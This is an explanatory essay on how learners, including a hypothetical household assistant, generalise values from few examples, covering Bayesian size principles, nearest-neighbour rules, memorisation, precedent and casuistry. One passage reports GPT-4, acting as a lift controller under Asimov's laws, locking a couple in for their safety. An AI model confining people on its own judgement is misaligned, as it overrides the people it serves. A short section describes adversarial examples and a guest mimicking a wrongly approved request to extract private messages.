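People often treat doing harm as worse than letting it happen, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that learners could arrive at such distinctions through the size principle. A rule against breaking promises covers only a person's own promises, so it is narrower than a rule requiring people to minimise promise-breaking by everyone. If every violation a child hears about is something a person did rather than allowed, the narrower rule explains the examples better.

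A blog post about the study, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes how participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged whether other cases broke it too. When the examples all showed somebody causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to similar acts but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. The researchers had to include omissions among the examples to teach participants that the rule covered them too. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants could infer that the rule was about acts from one sample violation in which somebody intentionally caused the outcome.

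In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir examine norms that apply only to some groups, which researchers usually explain by tribal biases. Neither line of work settles how people learn more complex standards, such as the duty to rescue or the prohibition of unreasonable risk. To learn these, people must compare acts and omissions with their alternatives, which is much harder to explain than how they learn a simple prohibition from a few examples.

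*Learning social rules* also raises an objection to the conclusion. Learning rules this way makes sense for arbitrary rules, and even for legal ones, but moral rules should not be arbitrary. People can ask what purpose a rule serves, then extend or change it to serve that purpose better. The post gives the example of a law that lets men vote but not women. Any purpose that would justify this distinction seems as arbitrary as dividing people by whether they were born on an odd or even date.

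The household assistant could have the same problem. It might stop reading messages aloud but leave one open on the kitchen screen as a guest walks in. If all the user's complaints were about reading aloud, the size principle favours a rule that permits this. An assistant that understood why she complained would turn the screen off. The two accounts are compatible if the learner's candidates include principles based on purposes, but someone still has to supply those candidates.

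### Learning how to generalise

A single violation was enough for Nichols's participants, even though one case in the household example favours the narrowest principle over the middle one by only five to one. An innate bias towards rules about acts could explain the stronger inference. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people could instead have learned to expect such rules, because most of the rules they have met are about acts. They call this expectation an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what kinds of generalisation tend to be true, and trace the term to the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

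In a common illustration, one bag contains only blue marbles, another only red and a third only white. A single green marble from a new bag then suggests that the rest of that bag is green too. Although the earlier bags provide no evidence about green marbles in particular, they show that marbles in the same bag share a colour, so one marble indicates the colour of the rest. Similarly, a traveller can learn which side of the road a country drives on from one car, because the traveller is already certain that everyone in a country drives on the same side.

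Suppose the household assistant has already learned seven other values from this user, and the principle of middling breadth proved correct each time. It starts with one imaginary observation of each of the three levels of breadth, which makes them equally likely before it learns anything. After the seven values, its prior for the middle level is (7 + 1)/(7 + 3) = 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others. Now the user objects to one private message. Dividing the priors by 10, 50 and 250 and rescaling gives posteriors of 0.38, 0.61 and 0.02. The probability that the diagnosis is covered is now 0.62, compared with 0.19 when the assistant had the same verdict but no earlier values to draw on.

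Xu and Tenenbaum's results may reflect this kind of learning. After seeing one object, adults accepted 76 per cent of the others of the same familiar kind, while children accepted 31 per cent in one experiment and 40 per cent in the other. The researchers suggest that adults have learned from experience that speakers usually name things by their familiar kind. If so, the adults learned more from one example because they had already learned from thousands of others.

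### Where the candidates come from

Each of these calculations needs a list of candidate principles. Xu and Tenenbaum show why the list can't include every possible set of situations with equal priors. The size principle would then always give the highest rank to the set that contains only the observed cases. Averaging over all the sets doesn't help, because it gives every unseen situation the same probability. A learner can generalise only if it excludes most of the logically possible principles from the start, or gives them almost no weight.

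How to generalise from a set of examples depends on the subject. If 60, 30 and 50 are healthy hormone levels, 47 is a better guess than 80 for another healthy level. If a teacher gives the same three numbers as examples of a mathematical concept, 80 is the better guess because it is a multiple of ten. The same formula applies in both cases, but the guesses differ because we know that healthy levels form ranges and that mathematical concepts often do not.

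Xu and Tenenbaum built their list of candidates from people's judgements of similarity. After the word task, each student rated the similarity of 403 pairs of objects, and a clustering procedure turned the average ratings into a tree of nested categories. The researchers had told the students to base these ratings on whatever had mattered to them in the word task. Much of the model's knowledge therefore came from the people whose behaviour it was meant to explain. The model can still be right about what happens when examples accumulate, but it doesn't explain how a learner without such ratings would find the categories.

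Gentner, a psychologist who replied to the Bayesian account, discusses a related difficulty. People usually find the letter pair AA more like BB than like AC, because they notice that AA and BB each contain two identical letters. Bayesian theorists have tried to derive this preference from the size principle. Even if they succeed, the learner must already have "two identical letters" among its candidate principles, and it may get that candidate by comparing the pairs. Analogy could thus supply the principles that later cases confirm or eliminate.

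Sizes are also hard to determine for values. Nobody knows how many situations involve a breach of confidence, and the count depends on whether two messages from the same friend are one situation or two. If the assistant estimated that the middle principle covered 20 situations instead of 50, the principle's posterior after three private messages would be 0.11 instead of 0.008. The choice of prior matters less as cases accumulate. Even if the assistant initially favoured the middle principle over the narrowest by 100 to 1, each private message would divide those odds by five, so three would bring them slightly below even. But this works only if the cases are independent and the sizes are right.

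### Do language models update in this way?

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied a task with a fixed list of candidates. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's preference gives each feature one of five weights. An ideal Bayesian program works out from the earlier choices which weights are probable, so the researchers could compare each model's recommendations with the program's. (The size principle plays no part here. The likelihood depends on how well a set of weights predicts the user's choice.)

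The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small language model. The original version agreed with the program about one time in three, roughly the rate expected by chance. A version fine-tuned on the user's true preferred flights agreed 69 per cent of the time, and one fine-tuned on the program's recommendations agreed 84 per cent. The program sometimes recommends the wrong flight, but its recommendations reflect what the evidence supports at that point, whereas the user's true choice can depend on preferences that no learner could yet have inferred. Some of the difference is unsurprising, since the researchers scored the models against the same program whose recommendations they had used to train one of them.

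The models' errors and internal workings provide further evidence. When the version trained on the program's recommendations was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and its last choice 17 per cent, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the version trained on true choices. The researchers also trained simple read-outs to recover beliefs about the user's preferences from the models' internal activity, then replaced some of this activity with a pattern typical of a particular preference. The program-trained version's recommendations changed much as Bayes' rule required, scoring 0.77 on a measure where chance is about 0.5. The other version scored 0.52.

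In a final comparison, the researchers fed each model's decoded beliefs into the exact calculation for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the ideal program from 84 to 86 per cent for the program-trained version, and from 69 to 78 per cent for the version trained on true choices. The second version had therefore learned information about the user that it did not fully use. An assistant may also notice that a user cares about confidences and still recommend something that ignores this.

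The pattern held for two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but the study does not show how models far larger than these would behave without such training. The flight task is also much simpler than learning a value from complaints. It has four known features, at most 625 combinations of weights, and a user who always prefers the best flight by her own standards. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their findings extend beyond such tasks.

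## How do wrong labels and rare cases affect the choice?

The user in the flight task never makes a mistake about her own preferences, but real users do. The size principle in its simple form doesn't allow for mistakes, so a single wrong label can give the true principle a likelihood of zero and rule it out for good. Researchers use the term *label noise* for labels that are wrong or on which competent judges differ. Combining many cases reduces the damage from any one such label. When a case is rare, though, the learner may never get a second verdict, which is a reason to trust the one it has.

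### Copying the nearest verdict

The *nearest-neighbour rule* is a precise version of copying the verdict of the most similar case. The learner describes every judged case by the same list of features and stores it with its label. For a new case, it measures the distance to each stored case and copies the label of the closest. The *k*-nearest-neighbour rule instead takes a majority vote among the *k* closest cases.

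Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, compared the one-neighbour rule with the best possible rule, one that knows how likely each label is for every description. Even that rule makes mistakes, and its error rate is the *Bayes error*, written R*. For two labels and unlimited data, they showed that

R* ≤ error of the one-neighbour rule ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

The Bayes error is above zero whenever cases with the same description get different labels. Suppose that of 100 requests that look identical to the household assistant, the user calls 70 wrong and 30 acceptable. The assistant does best by predicting "wrong" every time, and it will still be mistaken about 30 of them. The user may have mislabelled some requests, or the description may lack a feature that mattered to her, such as who sent the message. Disagreement among judges has the same effect. If each label comes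 from a randomly chosen judge and 30 per cent of judges find the disclosure acceptable, the Bayes error is 30 per cent even though no judge has made a mistake.

The upper bound follows from a short calculation. Suppose cases with a given description get their less common label with probability *r*. With unlimited data, the nearest stored case has practically the same description, so its label is drawn independently with the same probabilities. Copying that label fails when the two labels differ, which happens with probability *r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*r* = 2*r*(1 − *r*). Averaged over all descriptions, this is at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the Bayes error, with equality only if *r* is the same everywhere. If half of all cases have *r* = 0 and half have *r* = 0.2, the Bayes error is 10 per cent and copying fails 16 per cent of the time, compared with the upper bound of 18 per cent.

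The original proof required conditions on the data's distribution, but Devroye (1981) showed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* that the result holds without them. The error from using a single neighbour is therefore at most twice the best possible error, provided that the neighbour is near. An assistant with sixty stored verdicts often has no close match, so this limit often doesn't apply.

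### One noisy label or five

Suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and all the neighbours of a new case share one true verdict. A learner that copies one neighbour gets the truth wrong 10 per cent of the time. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

In practice, the only available check may be another label from the same noisy source. If a learner is wrong about the truth with probability *e*, it disagrees with such a label with probability 0.9*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*).

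| Neighbours consulted | Wrong about the true verdict | Disagrees with a fresh noisy label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 10.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of the truth | 0% | 10% |

The 10 per cent floor is the Bayes error, and the 18 per cent is Cover and Hart's upper bound. Scoring against noisy labels hides most of the improvement from using more neighbours. Going from one neighbour to five cuts the learner's true error rate nearly twelvefold, but its measured error falls by less than half.

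Larger votes also help in less simple cases. Devroye's *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* gives an upper limit on the error with unlimited data, which holds for every distribution and any odd *k* of at least five. The limit is 1.73 times the Bayes error for five neighbours and 1.09 times for 25.

The assumption that the neighbours share one true verdict matters as much as the noise rate. Suppose the household assistant has one stored verdict against telling a guest about a diagnosis, and the four next most similar cases are acceptable disclosures, such as what time the user would be home. The assistant now has to decide whether to mention a prescription, which the user would also object to. Copying the nearest case is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the vote of five is wrong 95 per cent of the time, because the four other cases outvote the relevant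 one unless at least two of them have wrong labels.

If all other new cases have five suitable neighbours, the vote makes fewer errors overall when cases like the prescription make up less than about 9.7 per cent of the total. Above that share, copying one neighbour makes fewer errors. The choice between one case and many therefore depends partly on the combined share of rare cases.

### Why a learner may have to trust single examples

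Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that rare cases are often numerous enough to matter. He wanted to explain why neural networks typically fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they get only 50 to 80 per cent of new examples right. Standard theory treats such close fitting as a fault. Feldman defined *memorisation* of an example as the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A high value means the learner could not have worked out the label from the other examples.

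In his model, the data consist of many kinds of case, and a learner cannot judge a kind well until it has seen at least one example. In photographs of birds, for instance, a kind might be one species seen from a certain angle in a certain setting. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, which statisticians call a *long tail*. A sample of *n* examples will contain some kinds exactly once. If such a kind makes up roughly one case in *n*, it will probably come up again, and remembering its label reduces future errors. If it is far rarer than that, remembering its label has almost no effect on future errors. The learner cannot tell from one example how rare the kind is, so it must memorise the labels of both sorts to get the reduction in errors.

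Feldman proves a lower limit on the error of any learner in this model:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ* × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong),

where *τ* is the expected frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once. He works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then one-offs, and *τ* is about 0.47/50,000. If there are two labels and the learner only guesses on the one-offs, it adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points, to a lowest achievable error of 8.5 per cent.

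The penalty depends on kinds with a frequency near 1/*n*. If every kind is either common or so rare that it will practically never recur, a learner loses almost no accuracy by ignoring the one-offs, however many there are. For the household assistant, it therefore matters whether a single odd complaint is about something that will happen again.

Label noise weakens the argument for fitting one-off labels but doesn't remove it. The expected error from ignoring such a label is proportional to how much more probable it is than the best alternative. With two labels that seemed equally likely beforehand and a noise rate of 10 per cent, that margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so ignoring the label adds 80 per cent as much error as it would without noise. At this noise rate, Bayes' rule implies that the learner should accept a lone label unless it had given that label less than a 10 per cent chance beforehand.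 When a wrong label belongs to a kind with many other examples, Feldman agrees that memorising it is unnecessary and can do harm. His theory therefore applies to rare kinds of case and the argument for majority votes to common ones, but a learner has to know which cases are of the same kind before it can tell which applies.

### Measurements on trained networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. This avoided retraining a network without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 per cent of training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images reduced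 accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6. The strongly memorised images included both mislabelled images and unusual but correctly labelled ones.

They also looked for training images that affected particular test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, 888 of the 10,000 test images depended noticeably on at least one memorised training image of the same category, and 774 of these depended on only one. Removing the influential training images cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72 to 45 per cent and hardly changed it on the rest. The theory predicts this pattern, since a memorised example should help only with its own kind. Almost all the strongest influences came from near-duplicate photographs. More than 80 per cent of the influences were weaker, and most of these were between training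 and test images that looked similar but came from different sets.

The networks in that study are small by today's standards, but newer work supports the same trade-off. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for suppressing memorisation during training. The method substantially improved accuracy when the researchers had added wrong labels. Without added wrong labels, it helped networks trained on a large part of the ImageNet training set but not those trained on smaller parts, even though the latter memorised more. A learner with few cases has fewer ways to replace a memorised verdict with a pattern.

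Memorised examples may also help a model with other kinds of cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model which has memorised rare features separately can sometimes handle a combination it has never seen. But memorising a label does not determine how it affects the model's answers on new cases. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks which had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on new images. This is another example of underspecification, although here the labels followed no principle that the networks could have learned.

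Other researchers have questioned how widely the theory applies. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when noise is high, and says it is unclear whether the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) also cites results to caution against overgeneralising the claim that memorisation is necessary.

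One-off examples also indicate how much the learner has yet to see. Alan Turing estimated that the probability of the next case being of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 12 of the household assistant's 60 verdicts concern kinds of situation that came up only once, it should expect about one in five new requests to be of a kind not in its records.

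*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applied this estimate to language models' false statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. A well-calibrated model will invent such facts at a rate close to the share that appeared only once in its training data, even if those data contain no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same idea but leaves out training examples whose answer is "I don't know". The earlier paper finds no similar statistical reason for models to invent systematic facts, such as arithmetic. Values probably include both sorts. An assistant can derive some verdicts from a principle about keeping confidences, but a user's dislike of having her middle name mentioned may be as arbitrary as a birthday, and the assistant has to remember it.

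### Disagreement that is not error

A majority vote removes mistakes by treating the less common verdict as a mistake. This goes wrong when judges differ because they hold different principles. Suppose 30 per cent of people think a voice assistant should never share an email's content with the user's partner, and the rest don't mind. A vote among five randomly chosen people allows sharing 84 per cent of the time, and a vote among 25 allows it 98 per cent of the time. Adding judges makes the result more stable, but also makes it more likely to be the one the 30 per cent consider wrong.

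The pooled labels cannot show whether this has happened, because they would look the same if everyone agreed that sharing was fine but each person gave the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. Asking the same people again would show whether the objections are slips or express a principle. If they are slips, two answers from one person will match only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas answers based on a principle will nearly always match. This comparison is possible only if the dataset records who gave each verdict.

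Modelling each judge separately leaves fewer cases to learn from, and more of them are the only one of their kind. Separate modelling was still worthwhile in the smart-home survey, where the model had sixty verdicts from each user. An assistant with only two or three verdicts from a user may do better starting from the common view, provided the user's own objections override it.

Limiting memorisation can disadvantage minorities even when nobody holds a vote. Feldman and Zhang argue that any technique that does this will reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups, because the learner has the fewest other examples of them to rely on. One such technique, differential privacy, guarantees that no single training example can have much effect on the finished model. In results that Feldman cites, a classifier for photographs of house numbers was 92.8 per cent accurate without this guarantee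 and 82.7 per cent with it, and other experiments found larger losses for less well-represented groups. These results concern rare kinds of example, and extending them to people with unusual principles is an inference. The mechanism is similar, though, because a learner that discounts whatever the rest of its data do not support will discount a sincere objection that few people share as well as a typing error.

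### Deliberate attacks

Someone may also look for a learner's errors on purpose. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to get a wrong label, such as a stop sign with a few marks that make a car's vision system read it as a yield sign. Similarly, suppose an assistant wrongly believes that the user approved an earlier request, because the user was out of earshot and so didn't complain. A guest who wants to hear the user's messages could word a new request to resemble that one.

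*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) measures robustness by how far an attacker must move an input before its label changes. Under the one-neighbour rule, every input closer to a mislabelled case than to any other stored case gets the same wrong label. An isolated mislabelled case affects a large region, because the region extends halfway to the next stored case in each direction.

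Collecting more data makes the region around each mistake smaller but doesn't make the rule robust. If one label in ten is wrong, a larger collection also contains more wrong labels, so the nearest one is closer to any given input. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of neighbours, the distance an attacker must move an input to change its predicted label shrinks towards zero as the data grow, wherever both labels can occur. With five neighbours, the attacker needs a spot where at least three of the five nearest labels are wrong, and a large enough collection has such a spot close to every input. The rule can still be highly accurate on ordinary inputs.

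The distance stops shrinking if *k*, the number of neighbours, grows fast enough. Wang and colleagues show that a vote becomes as robust as the best possible rule if *k* grows at least in proportion to √(*dn* log *n*), where *n* is the number of stored cases and *d* the number of features. Votes this large are often impractical. For 2,000 images of 784 pixels each, the expression gives about 3,450 neighbours, which is more than the number of images, although the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

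They therefore proposed pruning the stored cases and then copying one neighbour, a development of the "editing" that Wilson (1972) had analysed. Their algorithm takes a distance *r* and works in three steps:

1. It marks a case as reliable if a clear majority of the surrounding labels agrees with its own, and if the same holds, with the same label, for every other case within distance *r*.
2. It keeps all the reliable cases and removes as few others as possible, until no two cases with opposite labels are within *r* of each other.
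3. It judges new inputs by the nearest case that remains.

In tests against several attacks, the pruned rule did better than the ordinary one on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and at estimating the age of abalones (a kind of shellfish) from seven measurements. On handwritten 1s and 7s, which have far more features relative to the number of examples, it did slightly worse against some small alterations and better against large alterations when the attacker knew the training data.

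Nearest-neighbour rules are less fragile when the labels are clean. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared a nearest-neighbour rule with a neural network trained to resist attacks, using handwritten digits. Alterations that reduced the network's accuracy to zero left the nearest-neighbour rule at 78 per cent. Attacks designed against the nearest-neighbour rule itself produced digits that began to look like the ones they were meant to pass for. According to a proposed explanation described in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), the region around each stored image extends in directions in which genuine images do not vary, and attacks on neural networks are believed to exploit those directions.

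Pruning can also remove correct verdicts. The household assistant's verdict on the diagnosis has the opposite label to the harmless disclosures around it. If the assistant has marked one of those disclosures as reliable and it lies within *r* of the diagnosis, the algorithm has to delete the verdict on the diagnosis. A smaller *r* would keep that verdict, but would also keep a mislabelled case in the same position.

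## Should moral and legal judgement proceed from cases or from principles?

The pruning algorithm deletes the verdict on the diagnosis because it conflicts with the surrounding pattern. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the single case should give way in such conflicts. Some think people are surer of particular verdicts than of any general truth about right and wrong, and so must reject any principle that conflicts with a clear verdict. Others think a verdict that nobody can bring under a principle is only a reaction.

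### Judging from clear cases

Casuistry is a method of resolving moral problems by comparing them with cases already settled. Tallmon (2001), in *Casuistry*, places its golden age in the late Middle Ages. The word later came to mean making clever excuses, partly because Blaise Pascal accused confessors of letting rich sinners off lightly. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that the problem was its abuse, not the method itself.

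A casuist starts with the circumstances of the case (who did what, when, where and how) and then finds the *maxims* that bear on it. *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* describes maxims as short, rule-like sayings such as "tell the truth". Finally, the casuist compares the case with *paradigm cases*, which *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* describes as cases with a generally accepted solution.

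Suppose the household assistant's user has collapsed, and a message about her medicines arrives from her doctor while a paramedic is in the room. The maxims "keep confidences" and "help people in danger" both apply. Reading a private letter to an inquisitive visitor is clearly wrong, and telling a doctor what medicines an unconscious patient takes is clearly right. Reading the message to the paramedic is much more like the second case, so the assistant should do it. It can decide this without settling which maxim matters more in general. Jonsen adds, in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, that unusual circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm, which then affects how other cases are judged.

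In *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken*, Strong answers five objections to the method:

- it needs more shared opinion than modern societies have;
- it cannot produce agreement on controversial questions;
- it cannot criticise people's intuitions about cases;
- it gives different answers when people start from different paradigms;
- it cannot state the grounds of its conclusions.

Jonsen's version compares the problem with a single paradigm, and Strong thinks four of the five objections fail against it. He thinks all five fail against a version that uses two or more paradigms. An assistant that compared the doctor's message only with the visitor's letter would notice that both are private and stay silent. If it also compared the message with the case of the unconscious patient, it would see that the listener's reason for needing the information matters too.

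However, people may not have a suitable paradigm case. In interviews, fifteen general practitioners in South Australia discussed ethical dilemmas by comparing stories and anecdotes, but often without a clear paradigm case.

Casuists still use maxims, but Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* holds that moral judgement does not depend on principles at all. He argues that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Borrowing a book from a friend normally gives the borrower a reason to return it to him. But if the friend stole the book from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason to return it to him, not even one that the library's claim outweighs. A guest's presence usually counts against reading a message aloud, but it counts in favour if the message says that the guest's train has been cancelled. An assistant that gave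 "guest present" a fixed negative weight would get this case wrong, whatever the size of the weight.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can allow for such reversals. One such principle might be that borrowing something gives a reason to return it unless the lender had no right to it. Dancy's examples therefore refute principles that attach a fixed value to a single feature, but they do not show that every list of conditions must be incomplete. They still give a learner reason to store more about a case than the feature that seemed decisive at the time.

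### What principles add

A user who knows the assistant's principle can predict what it will do when her sister visits, and can object before it acts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, makes a similar argument for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles. The public can read and dispute such a list much more easily than thousands of ratings by paid annotators.

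Principles also help make verdicts consistent, since they require the same verdict wherever the same conditions hold, but consistency has limited value when the earlier verdict was mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that treating one person wrongly is no reason to treat the next person wrongly. Consistency matters more where either of two verdicts would have been acceptable, because changing the answer would treat similar people differently for no reason.

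The most serious objection to reasoning from cases is that analogies depend on general knowledge. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences. A knife resembles a gun if the question is about weapons and a teaspoon if it is about cutlery. Somebody has to know which similarities matter to the question, and that knowledge covers more than the two cases being compared.

Applying a principle takes judgement too. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* recalls Clouser and Gert's complaint that, without a theory to connect them, the four principles commonly used in medical ethics (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) were "merely names" for things to consider. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which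 forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple who seemed not to know about a lockdown for a deadly virus asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety. After a while it applied the same laws differently and released them, because keeping them there might do more harm.

In John Rawls's method, a person begins with considered judgements about cases, made calmly and with adequate information, and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either. Rawls called the point at which the principles and judgements fit together *reflective equilibrium*.

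Suppose the user accepts a principle against revealing confidences. It forbids telling the paramedic about her medicines, but she is sure that telling him would be right, so she adds an exception for emergencies. The principle also forbids telling her partner about a friend's pregnancy. She had thought that telling him would be harmless, but when she considers that the friend was trusting her alone, she keeps the principle and changes her mind about the case.

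Critics object that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong, and that people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria. The method also does little when there is only one judgement. The user's first complaint was compatible with three principles, and she could have adopted any of them without revising anything. Only further cases, such as the paramedic and the pregnancy, tested the principle.

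### What a precedent establishes

A private individual can abandon an earlier judgement that seems mistaken, but courts in England and the United States often cannot, because the doctrine of *stare decisis* requires them to follow certain earlier decisions. These binding decisions are called *precedents*. Caputo quotes an old definition on which a precedent can serve later cases as an "example or rule". A precedent used as a rule provides a general ruling, while one used as an example shows how a court dealt with particular facts, and later judges work out what follows for their own cases.

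The two uses differ when the scope of the ruling is unclear. In 1932 the House of Lords decided that a manufacturer could be liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, even though she had no contract with the manufacturer. The decision might have applied to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can cause injury if carelessly made. A court's reasoning helps to determine how broadly its decision applies, but does not always settle the question. Three years later, another court applied the decision to woollen underwear containing chemicals that had inflamed the wearer's skin, so a rule about drinks would have been too narrow.

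Courts can also decline to apply a precedent whose ruling seems to cover the new case. They do this by *distinguishing* it, which means pointing to a difference that justifies another result. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with property held in trust, which a trustee looks after for somebody else, the beneficiary. Its examples make a short line of cases:

1. **The gift.** A trustee wrongly gives trust property to a woman who knows nothing of the wrong. The court orders her to return it. It rests the decision on three facts: she received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and she paid nothing.
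2. **The loan.** Another recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. All three facts are present, so the earlier ruling appears to apply. The court nevertheless lets her keep the property because she relied on the gift to her own disadvantage.
3. **The land.** A third recipient received land, whereas the gift consisted of movable goods. She has not relied on it in any way. The judges think the decision about the gift was wrong and want to let her keep the land.

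In the loan case, the court's new ruling must retain the three facts from the earlier ruling and still support the earlier result. "Return the property unless you relied on it to your disadvantage" meets both conditions, because the woman in the gift case had not relied on hers.

In the land case, the judges must follow the precedent unless they can show that the difference between land and goods gives the recipient a better claim. They cannot rely on her good faith, since the first recipient also acted in good faith and still lost. Accepting that reason now would imply that the earlier court decided wrongly, which these judges have no power to declare.

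The practice of distinguishing precedents is hard to explain if a precedent is simply a rule. Lower courts may distinguish higher-court decisions that they have no power to overrule, so on that view they can rewrite a higher court's rules. Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, rejects rule-based theories as untenable. Another theory holds that the justification for a decision binds later courts, but courts may distinguish a precedent for good reasons that were not part of its justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia puts forward a third account, in which a precedent records how the reasons balanced on one set of facts, and later courts must treat that balance as correct.

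On this account, it is worth recording the facts that did not change a verdict. A bare rule taken from the gift case would omit the recipient's good faith, and a later court might then treat good faith as a new consideration. Likewise, if the user said it was wrong to read out a message to a guest even though the guest was an old friend, the assistant should record the friendship. Otherwise it may excuse the next disclosure because the listener is a friend.

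### Agreement without a shared theory

Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein disagreed about what should guide a judge when several rulings fit the precedents. Dworkin's ideal judge starts with possible principles, rejects those that don't fit past decisions, and then chooses the one that shows the law in its morally best light. Sunstein thinks judges should rely on low-level principles, just general enough to connect the new case with earlier ones. He calls the results *incompletely theorised agreements*, because judges can agree on an outcome and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about justice in general. Reasoning from cases is therefore attractive in a society whose members hold different moral views.

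Larry Alexander doubts that reasoning from past cases can justify anything. He argues that if some past decisions were wrong, a principle built to fit them must be wrong too, and he sees no reason to follow it instead of deciding the new case on its merits. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, argued that an analogy may suggest an answer, but the decision has to rest on the reasons or policies behind the earlier case rather than on a comparison of facts.

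Sunstein accepts that a judge needs some way to tell relevant similarities from irrelevant ones, but he argues that high-level principles leave judges even freer than analogies do. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, in which the United States Supreme Court allowed compulsory sterilisation in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used analogies, but Sunstein thinks he really reasoned from a principle of public welfare, without testing it against narrower principles that would have explained the same precedents. Sunstein later conceded that analogical reasoning needs some theory.

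The sceptics are right that an analogy needs a general premise, but that premise can be a determination rule of the kind Davies and Russell describe, which states what the outcome depends on without stating the outcome. A judge may know that liability depends on whether the buyer could have inspected the goods, and still need a precedent to learn whether the chance to inspect establishes liability or rules it out. Alexander's objection is strongest when nobody can say why a similarity matters, or when the precedent was wrong.

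### Programs built on cases

Computer scientists have built systems on both ideas. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, generated arguments about trade-secret disputes. It described each dispute by *dimensions*, such as how many outsiders the owner had told, which could favour one side more or less strongly. It argued for one side by citing the precedent that shared the most relevant dimensions with the new dispute, and for the other by distinguishing that precedent or citing a counterexample. Its designers chose the dimensions, so the knowledge of what mattered came from them. Ashley and others later built programs that taught students to argue from cases and predicted the outcomes of trade-secret disputes. In 2012 John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon formally defined how precedents constrain courts. In their definition, earlier decisions fix which reasons take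 priority over certain others.

Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO (2003) applied case-based reasoning to professional ethics, using published decisions of an American engineering society's ethics board. Given a new dilemma in a structured format, it suggested earlier decisions and relevant provisions of the society's code, but did not judge the dilemma itself. McLaren compared its suggestions with what the board had cited and found that SIROCCO did better than ordinary text retrieval. He observed that the code's very abstract provisions got much of their meaning from how the board had applied them in the past.

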